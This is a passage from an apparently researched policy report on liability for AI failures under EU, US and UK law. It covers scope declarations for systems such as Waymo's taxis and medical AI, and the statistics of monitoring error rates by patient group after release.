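A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but gets help with each. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The European Parliament and Council intended disclosure to include new documents that a defendant compiles from existing evidence. A patient might therefore obtain a table of errors by age that the developer had never drawn up, provided the developer had recorded patients' ages.

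A court must presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such complexity and say that claimants need not explain how an AI system works.

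The developer can rebut every presumption. In the example of the 30 deaths, a family might rely on the presumption that a missed alert caused a death from late treatment, but the developer could reply that two-thirds of the patients would have died anyway. There is already disagreement about how far the presumptions shift the burden of proof. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's analysis for businesses, notes that Sweden thinks they reverse the burden in practice, whereas the directive's recitals describe them as a way to avoid reversing it.

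#### Updates and contracts

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence does not apply to defects caused by software, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and being able to send updates counts as control. A developer could therefore be liable for failing to correct a model that became unsafe because a hospital's patients changed. That reading isn't certain, because the recitals discuss updates mainly as a response to security flaws and add that the law creates no duty to provide them.

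A hospital that substantially modifies an AI system can become liable as its manufacturer, but only if it makes the changes outside the original manufacturer's control. Changes that the original manufacturer authorises are within its control. A European hospital that retrained a model using the manufacturer's own procedure, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's model, would therefore probably not become liable as the manufacturer.

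Developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer's own ignorance does not excuse it. This defence looks weak if ordinary external validation would have revealed the problem.

The Directive makes it easier for injured people to be compensated. A developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes them, or pay them less because a third party, such as a careless hospital, contributed to the harm. But the ban on contracting out protects only the injured person. If national law allows it, a developer can compensate a patient in full and then use an indemnity to recover the money from the hospital, so contracts may still determine which company ends up paying.

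#### The losses it leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create a claim under it. The table applies these rules to the kinds of failure described earlier, as if each had happened in the EU under the new law.

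| Loss | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury after a missed sepsis alert | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Pedestrian hit by an automated car | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Home flooded after a warning program failed | Yes, for damage that a working program would have prevented |
| Hospital staff time spent on false alarms | No, because only people can claim, not organisations |
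| Job lost through transcription errors | No, because discrimination and lost pay are not enough |
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Only for physical or medically recognised psychological injury |
| Higher electricity bills after a poor forecast | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Victims may have claims under other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection. But the Directive's rules that help victims with evidence do not apply to those claims, which cover most of the losses from speech and face recognition.

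#### Start date and national progress

The Directive applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products marketed "after 9 December" and kept the old law for those marketed before that date, which left products launched on the day itself under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or retraining substantially modifies them, so many will come under the new law slowly.

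Each member state also has to pass its own law to implement the directive. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that month (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

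National versions also differ in ways that could affect claims about unequal errors. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's only lets them decide how a party presents existing evidence. A Danish patient might therefore be able to obtain the table of errors by age, while a Finnish patient might not. However, Finland gives developers no defence for undiscoverable defects.

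#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with some of the losses the first left out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, including discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Because claimants would still have had to establish fault, the remedy was weaker than strict liability, but it covered more kinds of harm.

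The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, and fines don't compensate victims. The Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses another gap, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

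### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. After a man released from custody was accused of killing her son, a mother sued the foundation behind the algorithm that New Jersey used to assess defendants before trial. In that case, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A developer's liability can therefore depend on the state and on how a judge describes the system.

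American claimants can usually demand extensive evidence from a defendant before trial, which has been difficult in many European countries. Lawyers often work for a share of the award, so an injured person can sue without paying them in advance. But most states bar product liability claims for purely financial loss, so a hospital that has only lost staff time must rely on its contract, which caps the damages. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state sales law, limits on damages for personal injury from consumer goods are presumed unfair, but limits on damages for commercial losses are not.

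US discrimination law may apply to developers in a way that the EU Directive does not. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The ruling made it harder for a developer to argue that only the employer can be responsible, though it did not decide whether the software discriminated.

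### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants to market a self-driving car in Great Britain must first obtain authorisation and take responsibility for how the car drives itself. The Act calls this company the *authorised self-driving entity*. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly requests it.

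The government can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must disclose. The standard requires the car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If regulators applied this only to average performance, a car could meet the standard and still be worse at detecting children.

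Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people injured. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else legally responsible. It still has to prove its case, but it is more likely to succeed than an injured pedestrian because it has lawyers, engineers and records of many similar accidents.

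This arrangement would be harder to apply in a hospital. Motor insurance is compulsory, and a car can record whether the software or a person was driving. A sepsis alert never takes over from clinicians, who keep making decisions before and after it appears. Even on the road, the protection covers only authorised vehicles, so a safety driver supervising an unauthorised test car, as in the Uber crash in Arizona, could still face prosecution. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

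## Declaring the conditions a system is designed for

Britain can hold a company responsible for how its self-driving car drives partly because each authorisation specifies where and when the car may drive itself. Few other AI systems have such clearly defined limits. A hospital that uses tumour software on patients it wasn't designed for may learn only after a mistake that the developer considers this misuse.

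A *scope declaration* is the developer's statement of the uses, people and conditions it designed a system for. The declaration helps decide who pays for a failure, because one inside the scope looks like the developer's fault, while one outside it looks like the fault of whoever used the system there.

### What a declaration has to contain

A declaration is useful in a dispute only if someone other than the developer can check it. The table shows what a checkable declaration might look like for a product based on the liver-tumour models that failed on small tumours. The equipment, places and conditions in it are invented.

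| Item | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Supports liver cancer care | Outlines liver tumours on CT scans for a radiologist to check |
| People | Patients with liver cancer | Patients who have had the same oil-based treatment as the training patients |
| Equipment | Modern scanners | Listed scanner models, with slices up to 3 millimetres thick |
| Places | Hospitals | Hospitals that have first tested the software on 100 of their own scans |
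| Conditions | Good-quality images | Scans with contrast dye and the whole liver in view |
| Known failures | May miss some tumours | Failed on 61% to 76% of patients with less than 5 millilitres of tumour |
| Group error rates | Tested on diverse patients | Failure rate by age, sex and tumour size, with the number of patients in each group |

The number of patients matters because small groups produce unreliable error rates. Suppose a developer declares that its software misses 10% of cases in patients over 80, and a hospital finds that it misses 20%. If the hospital counted 10 misses in 50 cases, chance would produce at least that many misses only about 2% of the time. If it counted 4 misses in 20 cases, the probability would be about 13%, and the developer could reasonably attribute the result to chance.

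Combinations of conditions are harder to declare than single conditions. A developer may have tested a pedestrian detector on children, in rain and at night, but never on a child in the rain at night. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, and the test data may include almost no examples of many of them. A declaration that lists the six conditions separately implies that the system can handle all 64 combinations.

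### Waymo's statement for California

An automated vehicle's scope declaration is called its *operational design domain*. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* describes where the company's driverless taxis may operate in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current version in November 2025.

The statement is very broad. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits and times of day. It also covers all weather, including rain and fog, except that the cars may not drive without a human driver when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A map limits the service to parts of Northern and Southern California.

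This statement settles some disputes in advance. If a driverless Waymo hit someone in thick fog at 3 a.m. on an unlit rural road inside the mapped area, the company could not argue that it had never meant the car to drive in those conditions. Darkness, in which the automatic braking systems failed in the American Automobile Association's tests, is plainly within scope. Snow is less clear, because the statement doesn't define "widespread". One icy bridge is presumably within scope, but a lawyer could argue about a street with ice along half its length.

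The larger gap is that the statement doesn't mention children, wheelchair users or roadworkers. It also includes no error rates or known failures. It therefore establishes where Waymo accepts that its cars should work, but not how well or for whom.

The limits can also change from day to day. Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. This is a sensible precaution, but someone injured by one of the cars can't tell from the public statement which limits applied to it at the time, and would need Waymo's own records to find out.

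A self-driving car that meets conditions outside its current limits should put itself in a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping safely. But a stopped car can cause problems for others. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes a protest from San Diego's public transport agency, which feared that Waymo's cars could block its buses and trolleys and cited a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. Staff at the commission, which regulates Waymo's paid passenger service, ruled the protest out of scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and the commission had already decided not to give local governments control.

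The agency's passengers belong to the deployment population but had little say over the scope. Still, the commission received 29 responses in favour of it, including some from groups representing blind people and cyclists. Before adding a city, Waymo must also apply to the DMV and satisfy it that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, a company must describe its *safety case*, the structured argument that its vehicles are safe, and explain how its evidence supports that argument. It does not have to submit all the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The public can check even less of the evidence than the DMV can. The DMV also chose not to prescribe a single safety standard, since several recognised approaches exist. That choice is reasonable for a young technology, but it makes companies'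 safety claims hard to compare.

### Narrow and broad declarations

Waymo builds the system and runs the service, so it has no customer to blame and gives up little by declaring a broad scope. A developer that sells to hospitals or police forces has more to gain from declaring a narrow one.

In the earlier triage example, the system does $100,000 of harm a month for 10 months, and the developer's share was 10%. Suppose a clear, broad declaration would raise the chance of attribution from 0.4 to 0.8, and a narrow one that excludes the harmed patients would lower it to 0.2.

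| Declaration | Attribution | Developer's share | Developer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.4 | 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Broad | 0.8 | 20% | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Narrow | 0.2 | 5% | $50,000 | $950,000 |

The broad declaration costs the developer $150,000 more than the narrow one. A developer that cared only about money would not choose it unless the wider scope brought in at least that much extra profit. Buyers could make the wider scope that profitable by refusing products with narrow scopes, but they would have to read the declaration and have another product to choose.

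Even with the broad declaration, this developer would not spend $300,000 on the training data that would prevent the harm. If attribution were certain, its share of the cost would still be only 25%, or $250,000. If the probability of attribution were 0.8 and the probability of detection rose from 0.5 to 0.8, its share would be 32%, or $320,000, and the data would be worth buying.

A narrow declaration can also prevent harm. If the hospital reads the exclusion and keeps half of the excluded patients away from the system, the total harm falls from $1 million to $500,000. A warning about a real weakness is valuable even though it also protects the developer. But a developer can put the same exclusion where no nurse will see it, let the system run on everyone, and point to the exclusion after someone is hurt.

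### Making evasion harder

One safeguard is to require evidence for each claim in a declaration. A developer that declares its software suitable for all adults, for example, would have to give results for older adults or state that it has none. This would stop a company from winning customers with a broad declaration and then treating every failure as an unforeseeable exception.

Technical limits are a better test of whether a developer is serious about an exclusion. The file for a medical scan normally records the patient's date of birth, so software for adults could refuse to process a child's scan. A developer that could have added this check but didn't is in a weak position to blame the hospital. If the developer did add the check and the hospital deliberately switched it off, the hospital should bear more of the loss.

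Software can't enforce some limits automatically. An X-ray doesn't show that local doctors label a disease differently, and a telephone service can't detect a caller's accent before the caller speaks. Refusing to answer can also be dangerous in an emergency, when an imperfect answer may be better than none. In that case, the software could let a doctor override the limit and record why.

Regulators can set limits too. Under California's new rules, heavy driverless trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between depots, warehouses and similar sites. The DMV proposed requiring companies to list every route, but it dropped the idea after they objected to the burden. If a truck hits someone on a residential street, the parties may now argue about whether the route was direct.

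The third safeguard is to hold developers responsible for foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. British police inspectors found officers searching with blurred photographs, so a company that sells face search software should expect this and design for it, for example by rejecting images below a minimum quality. The new Product Liability Directive also requires courts to consider foreseeable use, and under its recitals a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

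### Excluding the people who are hardest to serve

Stricter rules on declarations might lead developers to exclude the groups for whom their systems work worst. Suppose a developer earns $40,000 a year in fees for patients over 80 but expects to pay $60,000 in compensation for them. Its cheapest option may be to declare the product unsuitable for these patients. The product's worst-group error rate would then improve because the table would no longer include them.

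Whether excluding these patients harms them depends on the care they would otherwise get. Suppose doctors working alone miss 40 of every 100 cases among them, and doctors using the software miss 25. Excluding them then leads to 15 more missed cases per 100, even if the software misses only 10 per 100 among younger patients. If doctors alone would miss only 20, the exclusion prevents 5 missed cases. A declaration should therefore compare the system with existing care for each excluded group, as well as with its own performance on other groups. Developers often won't have the data to compare it with existing care, and collecting that data would cost money.

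This is a serious objection to penalising unequal error rates without considering the alternative, but a weaker one to declarations themselves, because a developer can already neglect a group by collecting little data on it and never mentioning it. With an explicit exclusion, the buyer at least knows about the gap. A public hospital can then ask for a product that covers everyone it treats, or help pay for the missing data. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 80 would know not to buy the product.

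Discrimination law may forbid developers from excluding some groups of people, and excluding others is impossible in practice. A developer whose system operates in public can narrow the places and conditions in its declaration, but it has little control over which people the system encounters. Waymo can keep its cars off snowy roads, for example, but it can't stop children from using the pavement. It is not known how often companies would exclude groups that are difficult for their other systems to handle, partly because so few current documents give results by group.

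### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the AI Act would require much of what a testable declaration needs, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers must use training and test data that are relevant, that sufficiently represent the people the system is intended to be used on, and that take account of the place and setting where it will be used. They must also check the data for biases and gaps.

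Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the risks from foreseeable misuse. According to the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, the instructions must also describe performance for "specific persons or groups of persons", but only "when appropriate", which the Act doesn't define. Group results seem appropriate for any medical or face recognition system, but a developer has some room to argue otherwise.

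Both articles depend heavily on the purpose that the developer declares. A developer that declares a system for use on adults in one country doesn't need data on children or on people elsewhere, and the group results need only cover people in the declared scope. Deployers must follow the instructions. A narrow declaration can therefore reduce both the developer's legal duties and its chance of being blamed. But the Act counts promotional and sales material as part of the declared purpose, so a company that advertises a product for everyone and restricts it in the manual creates evidence against itself.

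The EU has postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and compliance was more burdensome than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the table shows which date applies to each kind of system discussed earlier.

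| System | When Articles 10 and 13 apply |
|---|---|
| Software that scores job interviews, or police face searches | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| A tumour detector that needs outside assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| A self-driving car | Not directly; vehicle law will adopt corresponding requirements |
| Ordinary dictation software | Not at all, unless it serves a high-risk purpose |

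Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements for a regulated product if the law on that product gives equal protection, so the rules for medical devices may differ.

One amendment gives more weight to the developer's description of a system. An AI component of a regulated product can be high-risk because it performs a safety function. Under the amended recitals, the developer determines whether safety is an intended purpose, and functions solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance are not safety functions. This avoids burdening harmless features, but it also gives developers a reason to present borderline features as conveniences.

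Another amendment makes group error rates easier to calculate. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, subject to safeguards. A hospital may therefore have a firmer legal basis for checking a developer's figures against its own patients, though the permission doesn't require anyone to check.

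### Medical device labels in the United States

US regulations already require some medical AI to carry something close to a full scope declaration. For software that marks suspected abnormalities on medical images, the FDA requires the label to describe the intended patients, users, compatible equipment and test results. The label must also warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality or "certain subpopulations". Test results must be broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment, but the regulation doesn't expressly mention race, sex or age in that requirement.

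The general rules for other prescription devices are looser. They require the label to give practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including hazards and precautions, but don't specifically require error rates by group. American doctors may legally use a device in ways its label doesn't cover. Under the FDA's definition of intended use, a company's knowledge that doctors do this does not by itself make the company responsible for the new use. A developer could know that hospitals were using its software for adults on teenagers and still leave teenagers out of the declared scope. An injured patient could sue, but the label would help the developer's defence.

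Public documents are much less complete than a good label would be. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that Siontis and colleagues examined public information on 903 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by August 2024. They found clinical performance studies for 505 of them. For almost a quarter of the devices, the developer reported doing no such study, and for nearly a fifth it was unclear whether one had been done. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave information by sex and 117 by age, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. Sensitivity and specificity were typically missing too.

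Lin and colleagues found similar gaps. Both studies relied on public documents, so buyers and the FDA may have seen more. But a patient or an independent researcher would usually have no declared error rate for a group to compare with what happened.

### The disclosure rule that the US is removing

Many of the prediction tools built into hospital record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. A different federal rule has covered them since January 2025. It required federally certified record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool that came with it, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

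The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to "fully remove" this "model card", according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule does so, although it removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria rather than the 34 ONC had planned. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US government's audit office, confirms that the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and that most of it takes effect on 28 December.

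ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the burden discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show what the cards cost.

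ONC is probably right that a nurse on a night shift won't read 31 entries about an alert. But some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and check software. A large majority of comments opposed the removal. The lack of proven benefit is also weak evidence against a requirement that had existed for less than two years. However, the cards did not guarantee a complete declaration, because developers could mark some items, including external validation results, as unavailable.

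ONC also argued that safety should be left to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. For tools that the FDA doesn't review, that leaves only the discrimination rule, which requires hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they use. Hospitals will still have that duty after they lose guaranteed access to the developer's information.

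Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may not be able to.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have a usable declaration

A developer of tumour software can name the patients it is designed for, but the developer of a large language model may not know whether a customer will use it to write adverts, summarise medical notes or rank job applicants. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat this as the central problem, because fairness depends on context and a general-purpose model has no fixed context. They doubt that careful choice of training data can guarantee fairness in every later use, since researchers understand little about how such choices affect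 particular applications.

Raman and colleagues propose dividing the work between developers and deployers. Developers would disclose whom they supply and fund or enable research on how their design choices affect different groups. Deployers, who are closer to the users, would disclose information about those users and test the finished system. This gives each task to the party with the relevant knowledge, but it leaves much of the testing to deployers. Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure alone does not guarantee accountability.

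The AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers of general-purpose models must tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a developer for that use. The original developer must normally help that company with information and technical access, unless the developer has clearly ruled out such a change. The original developer can therefore avoid much of the work by excluding high-risk uses in a single sentence, even if it has good reason to expect them.

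A warning may achieve little without a technical limit, as OpenAI's Whisper shows. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI acknowledges lower accuracy for some accents and dialects and recommends against using the model in high-risk domains. Anyone can download the model, and nothing in it prevents such use. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper.

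A usable declaration is more realistic for a tool like Nabla's than for the underlying model. The tool's maker knows that the speakers are doctors and patients, chooses the microphone settings and the filter that removes silence, and can measure errors in drug names separately for each accent. It can't promise that its results will last, because the model's developer may replace the model with one that makes different mistakes. The declaration would have to name the exact model version tested, and the tool's maker would need to repeat the tests before switching versions.

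## Monitoring performance by group after release

A scope declaration describes how a system performed in tests before release. The system's patients, equipment and software may change afterwards, and it may also perform poorly for a group that was too small to study in those tests. *Post-market monitoring* means collecting evidence on how a system performs after release. In the model of the developer's share, monitoring mainly raises *d*, the chance of detection, but it can also shorten *T*, the time to correction.

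### The steps

A hospital that wanted to monitor a sepsis alert by group would have to do six things:

1. Record each patient's data and score, the model version and the cut-off in use at the time.
2. Find out which patients developed sepsis, including those the system did not flag.
3. Calculate the sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately for each group.
4. Decide in advance how far a rate can move before someone has to act.
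5. When a rate passes that level, investigate whether the cause is the model, the data it receives, the way staff respond or chance.
6. Report the problem to the developer and, where the law requires it, to the regulator.

Finding the true outcomes is often the most expensive step. Staff will check the patients the system flags, which shows how many flags were correct but not how many sick patients the system missed. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and the system has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, it misses 3 of the 20 who are sick, and those 3 are among the 885 it did not flag. Finding each missed case would therefore require checking about 295 records on average. A computer can check them if they already contain a reliable diagnosis, but otherwise an expert has to.

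Sensitivity also needs its own alert, because an alert based on overall accuracy can miss a test's failure to detect a rare disease. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for smaller companies, gives the example of an alert when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. For a disease with 2% prevalence, that alert might never go off. If the test stopped detecting the disease altogether in one group, its overall accuracy in that group would fall by only 1.7 percentage points, because 98% of the group is healthy.

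### Watching inputs and measuring errors

Many monitoring programmes watch the inputs for change because this requires no outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts patients into bands, by age for example, and compares the share in each band in the training data, p, with the share now, q:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i)

The same guide suggests an alert when the PSI exceeds 0.25. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 55%, the PSI is 0.26 and the alert goes off, even if the system works as well as before for both age groups.

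The index can also miss a serious fault. Suppose blood test results are divided into ten equally common bands, and a clinic that treats 5% of the patients installs a faulty machine that puts every result in the top band. The PSI for all patients is only about 0.02, although every reading from that clinic is unreliable. Calculating the index for each clinic would expose the fault at once, but only if someone thought to group patients by clinic. Even that check may miss a concept shift.

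Inputs also change constantly for harmless reasons. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts on medical AI. One said that their model's predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. Another described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. A check on inputs might have caught the problem much sooner, so it is worth having as an easy first warning. But finding out whether errors have increased, and for whom, requires data on outcomes.

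*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating both kinds of monitoring as formal statistical tests, which would replace some of the guesswork about when to intervene. It lists the shortage of labelled outcomes and the difficulty of identifying affected subgroups as open problems.

### How many cases a small group needs

Suppose a developer declares a sensitivity of p₀ and a hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to p₁. With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size), the number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

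n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75% requires about 113 patients with the disease. At 2% prevalence, the hospital has to follow about 5,700 patients to find that many. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up 5% of its patients, it has to follow about 113,000, assuming the disease is equally common in that group.

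| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed to check the overall figure | Patients needed to check a group of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 30 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 85% to 75% | 113 | 5,700 | 113,000 |
| 85% to 80% | 430 | 21,500 | 430,000 |

These figures are for comparing one group with a fixed, declared value. Comparing two groups takes more cases because both rates are uncertain. For example, distinguishing a rate of 85% in one group from 75% in another takes about 250 confirmed cases in each.

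Tuttle and colleagues studied Epic's sepsis model at three Tufts hospitals and reported similar performance across races, with a sensitivity of 60% for Black patients and 63% for White patients. But the hospitals had only 77 sepsis cases among Black patients in 77 days, so the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 71%. Detecting a later fall from 60% to 50% would take about 190 cases. At the same rate, the three hospitals would reach that number in just over six months, but a single small hospital might need many years.

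Patients are at risk while the hospital waits for enough data. If sensitivity has already fallen from 85% to 75%, the system will miss about 11 more patients than it would have at 85% by the time the hospital has its 113 cases. Checking the figures more often does not solve this, because more checks produce more false alarms. A hospital that tested ten groups every month at the 5% significance level would expect about six false alarms a year, three of them for apparent declines in performance.

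### Combining hospitals and recording group membership

Hospitals can get an answer sooner by pooling their results. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would need more than five years to follow 113,000, but 20 such hospitals together would need less than four months. The developer is usually best placed to organise the pooling because it supplies all of them.

Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same system and agree on a definition of sepsis. If each hospital has trained the system locally, as many do with version 2 of Epic's model, a fault at one might not exist at the others, and a pooled average could hide it. A sensible approach would be to publish each hospital's figure alongside the pooled one, with a warning about how uncertain the individual figures are.

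Privacy law limits what deployers can share. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets deployers use sensitive data to check for bias but keeps the original AI Act's safeguards, including a ban on passing such data to other parties. A hospital relying on this permission therefore could not send the developer each patient's ethnicity. It could probably send totals, such as 20 missed cases among 80 Black patients with sepsis, though a very small total might still identify someone.

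Hospitals usually record age and sex, but a dictation service rarely knows its users' first language, and a carmaker does not know the skin tone of the pedestrians its cars pass. Asking every user would be intrusive, and inferring ethnicity from a name or a voice would introduce errors. A developer could pay a panel of volunteers with different accents to test each new version of its software. This would reveal many failures without collecting sensitive data from customers, but it would miss problems that arise only in real conditions, such as a noisy call centre.

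### Late, altered and missing outcomes

Even a large sample can mislead when outcomes arrive long after the prediction. A model that predicts opioid use three to six months after surgery can't have a complete error rate for at least six months, and a cancer that a scan missed may take years to appear. By then the developer may have released several new versions, so the finding may apply to a model that nobody uses anymore.

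Successful treatment can make an alert look worse than it is. Suppose 125 patients would deteriorate without early treatment, and an alert flags 100 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Staff treat those 100 promptly, and half never deteriorate. The records then show 75 patients who deteriorated, of whom the alert had flagged 50, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. If staff ignored the alerts for another group of 125 similar patients, the measured sensitivity for that group would remain at 80%, and the alert would appear to work worse for the group it had helped.

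An alert can also help create the outcome it predicts. For example, it may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. A hospital can avoid these effects by running the system silently, so that nobody acts on the scores, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. Once an alert is in use, the cleanest test would be to withhold it for a few randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to justify if the alert seems to help patients.

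People whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which lowers the average failure rate. Suppose a telephone service fails on 80% of calls from 40 people with strong accents and on 10% of calls from 60 people with milder ones. If each person calls equally often, the overall failure rate is 38%. If the 40 people stop calling, it falls to 10%, though the service has not improved for anyone. A company should also track how many people in each group abandon a call or never return, and it may need to survey former customers to learn why.

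### Systems that decline uncertain cases

Some systems withhold an answer when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This can prevent many errors, as it did with the liver tumour models, but the benefits may not reach every group. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Withholding uncertain answers generally improved average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and it sometimes lowered the worst-served group's accuracy on the cases the models still answered.

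Declining uncertain cases is a poor substitute for fixing a model. It can lower accuracy on the remaining cases, because a model that relies on a shortcut may be confidently wrong. For example, a network that uses chest drains to recognise collapsed lungs might be very confident that a patient without a drain is healthy. If it declines only uncertain cases, it will still make that mistake and may decline cases it would have got right. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that declining cases helped all groups more evenly when the model had already been trained, with Group DRO, to have similar accuracy across groups.

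Declining cases also gives staff more work, and some groups of patients may need manual review more often than others. Suppose a system declines 10% of cases from a group of 900 patients and 40% of cases from a group of 100. Staff have to review 130 cases by hand, and 40 of them come from the smaller group. If the hospital has no reviewer at night, patients in that group will more often wait until morning.

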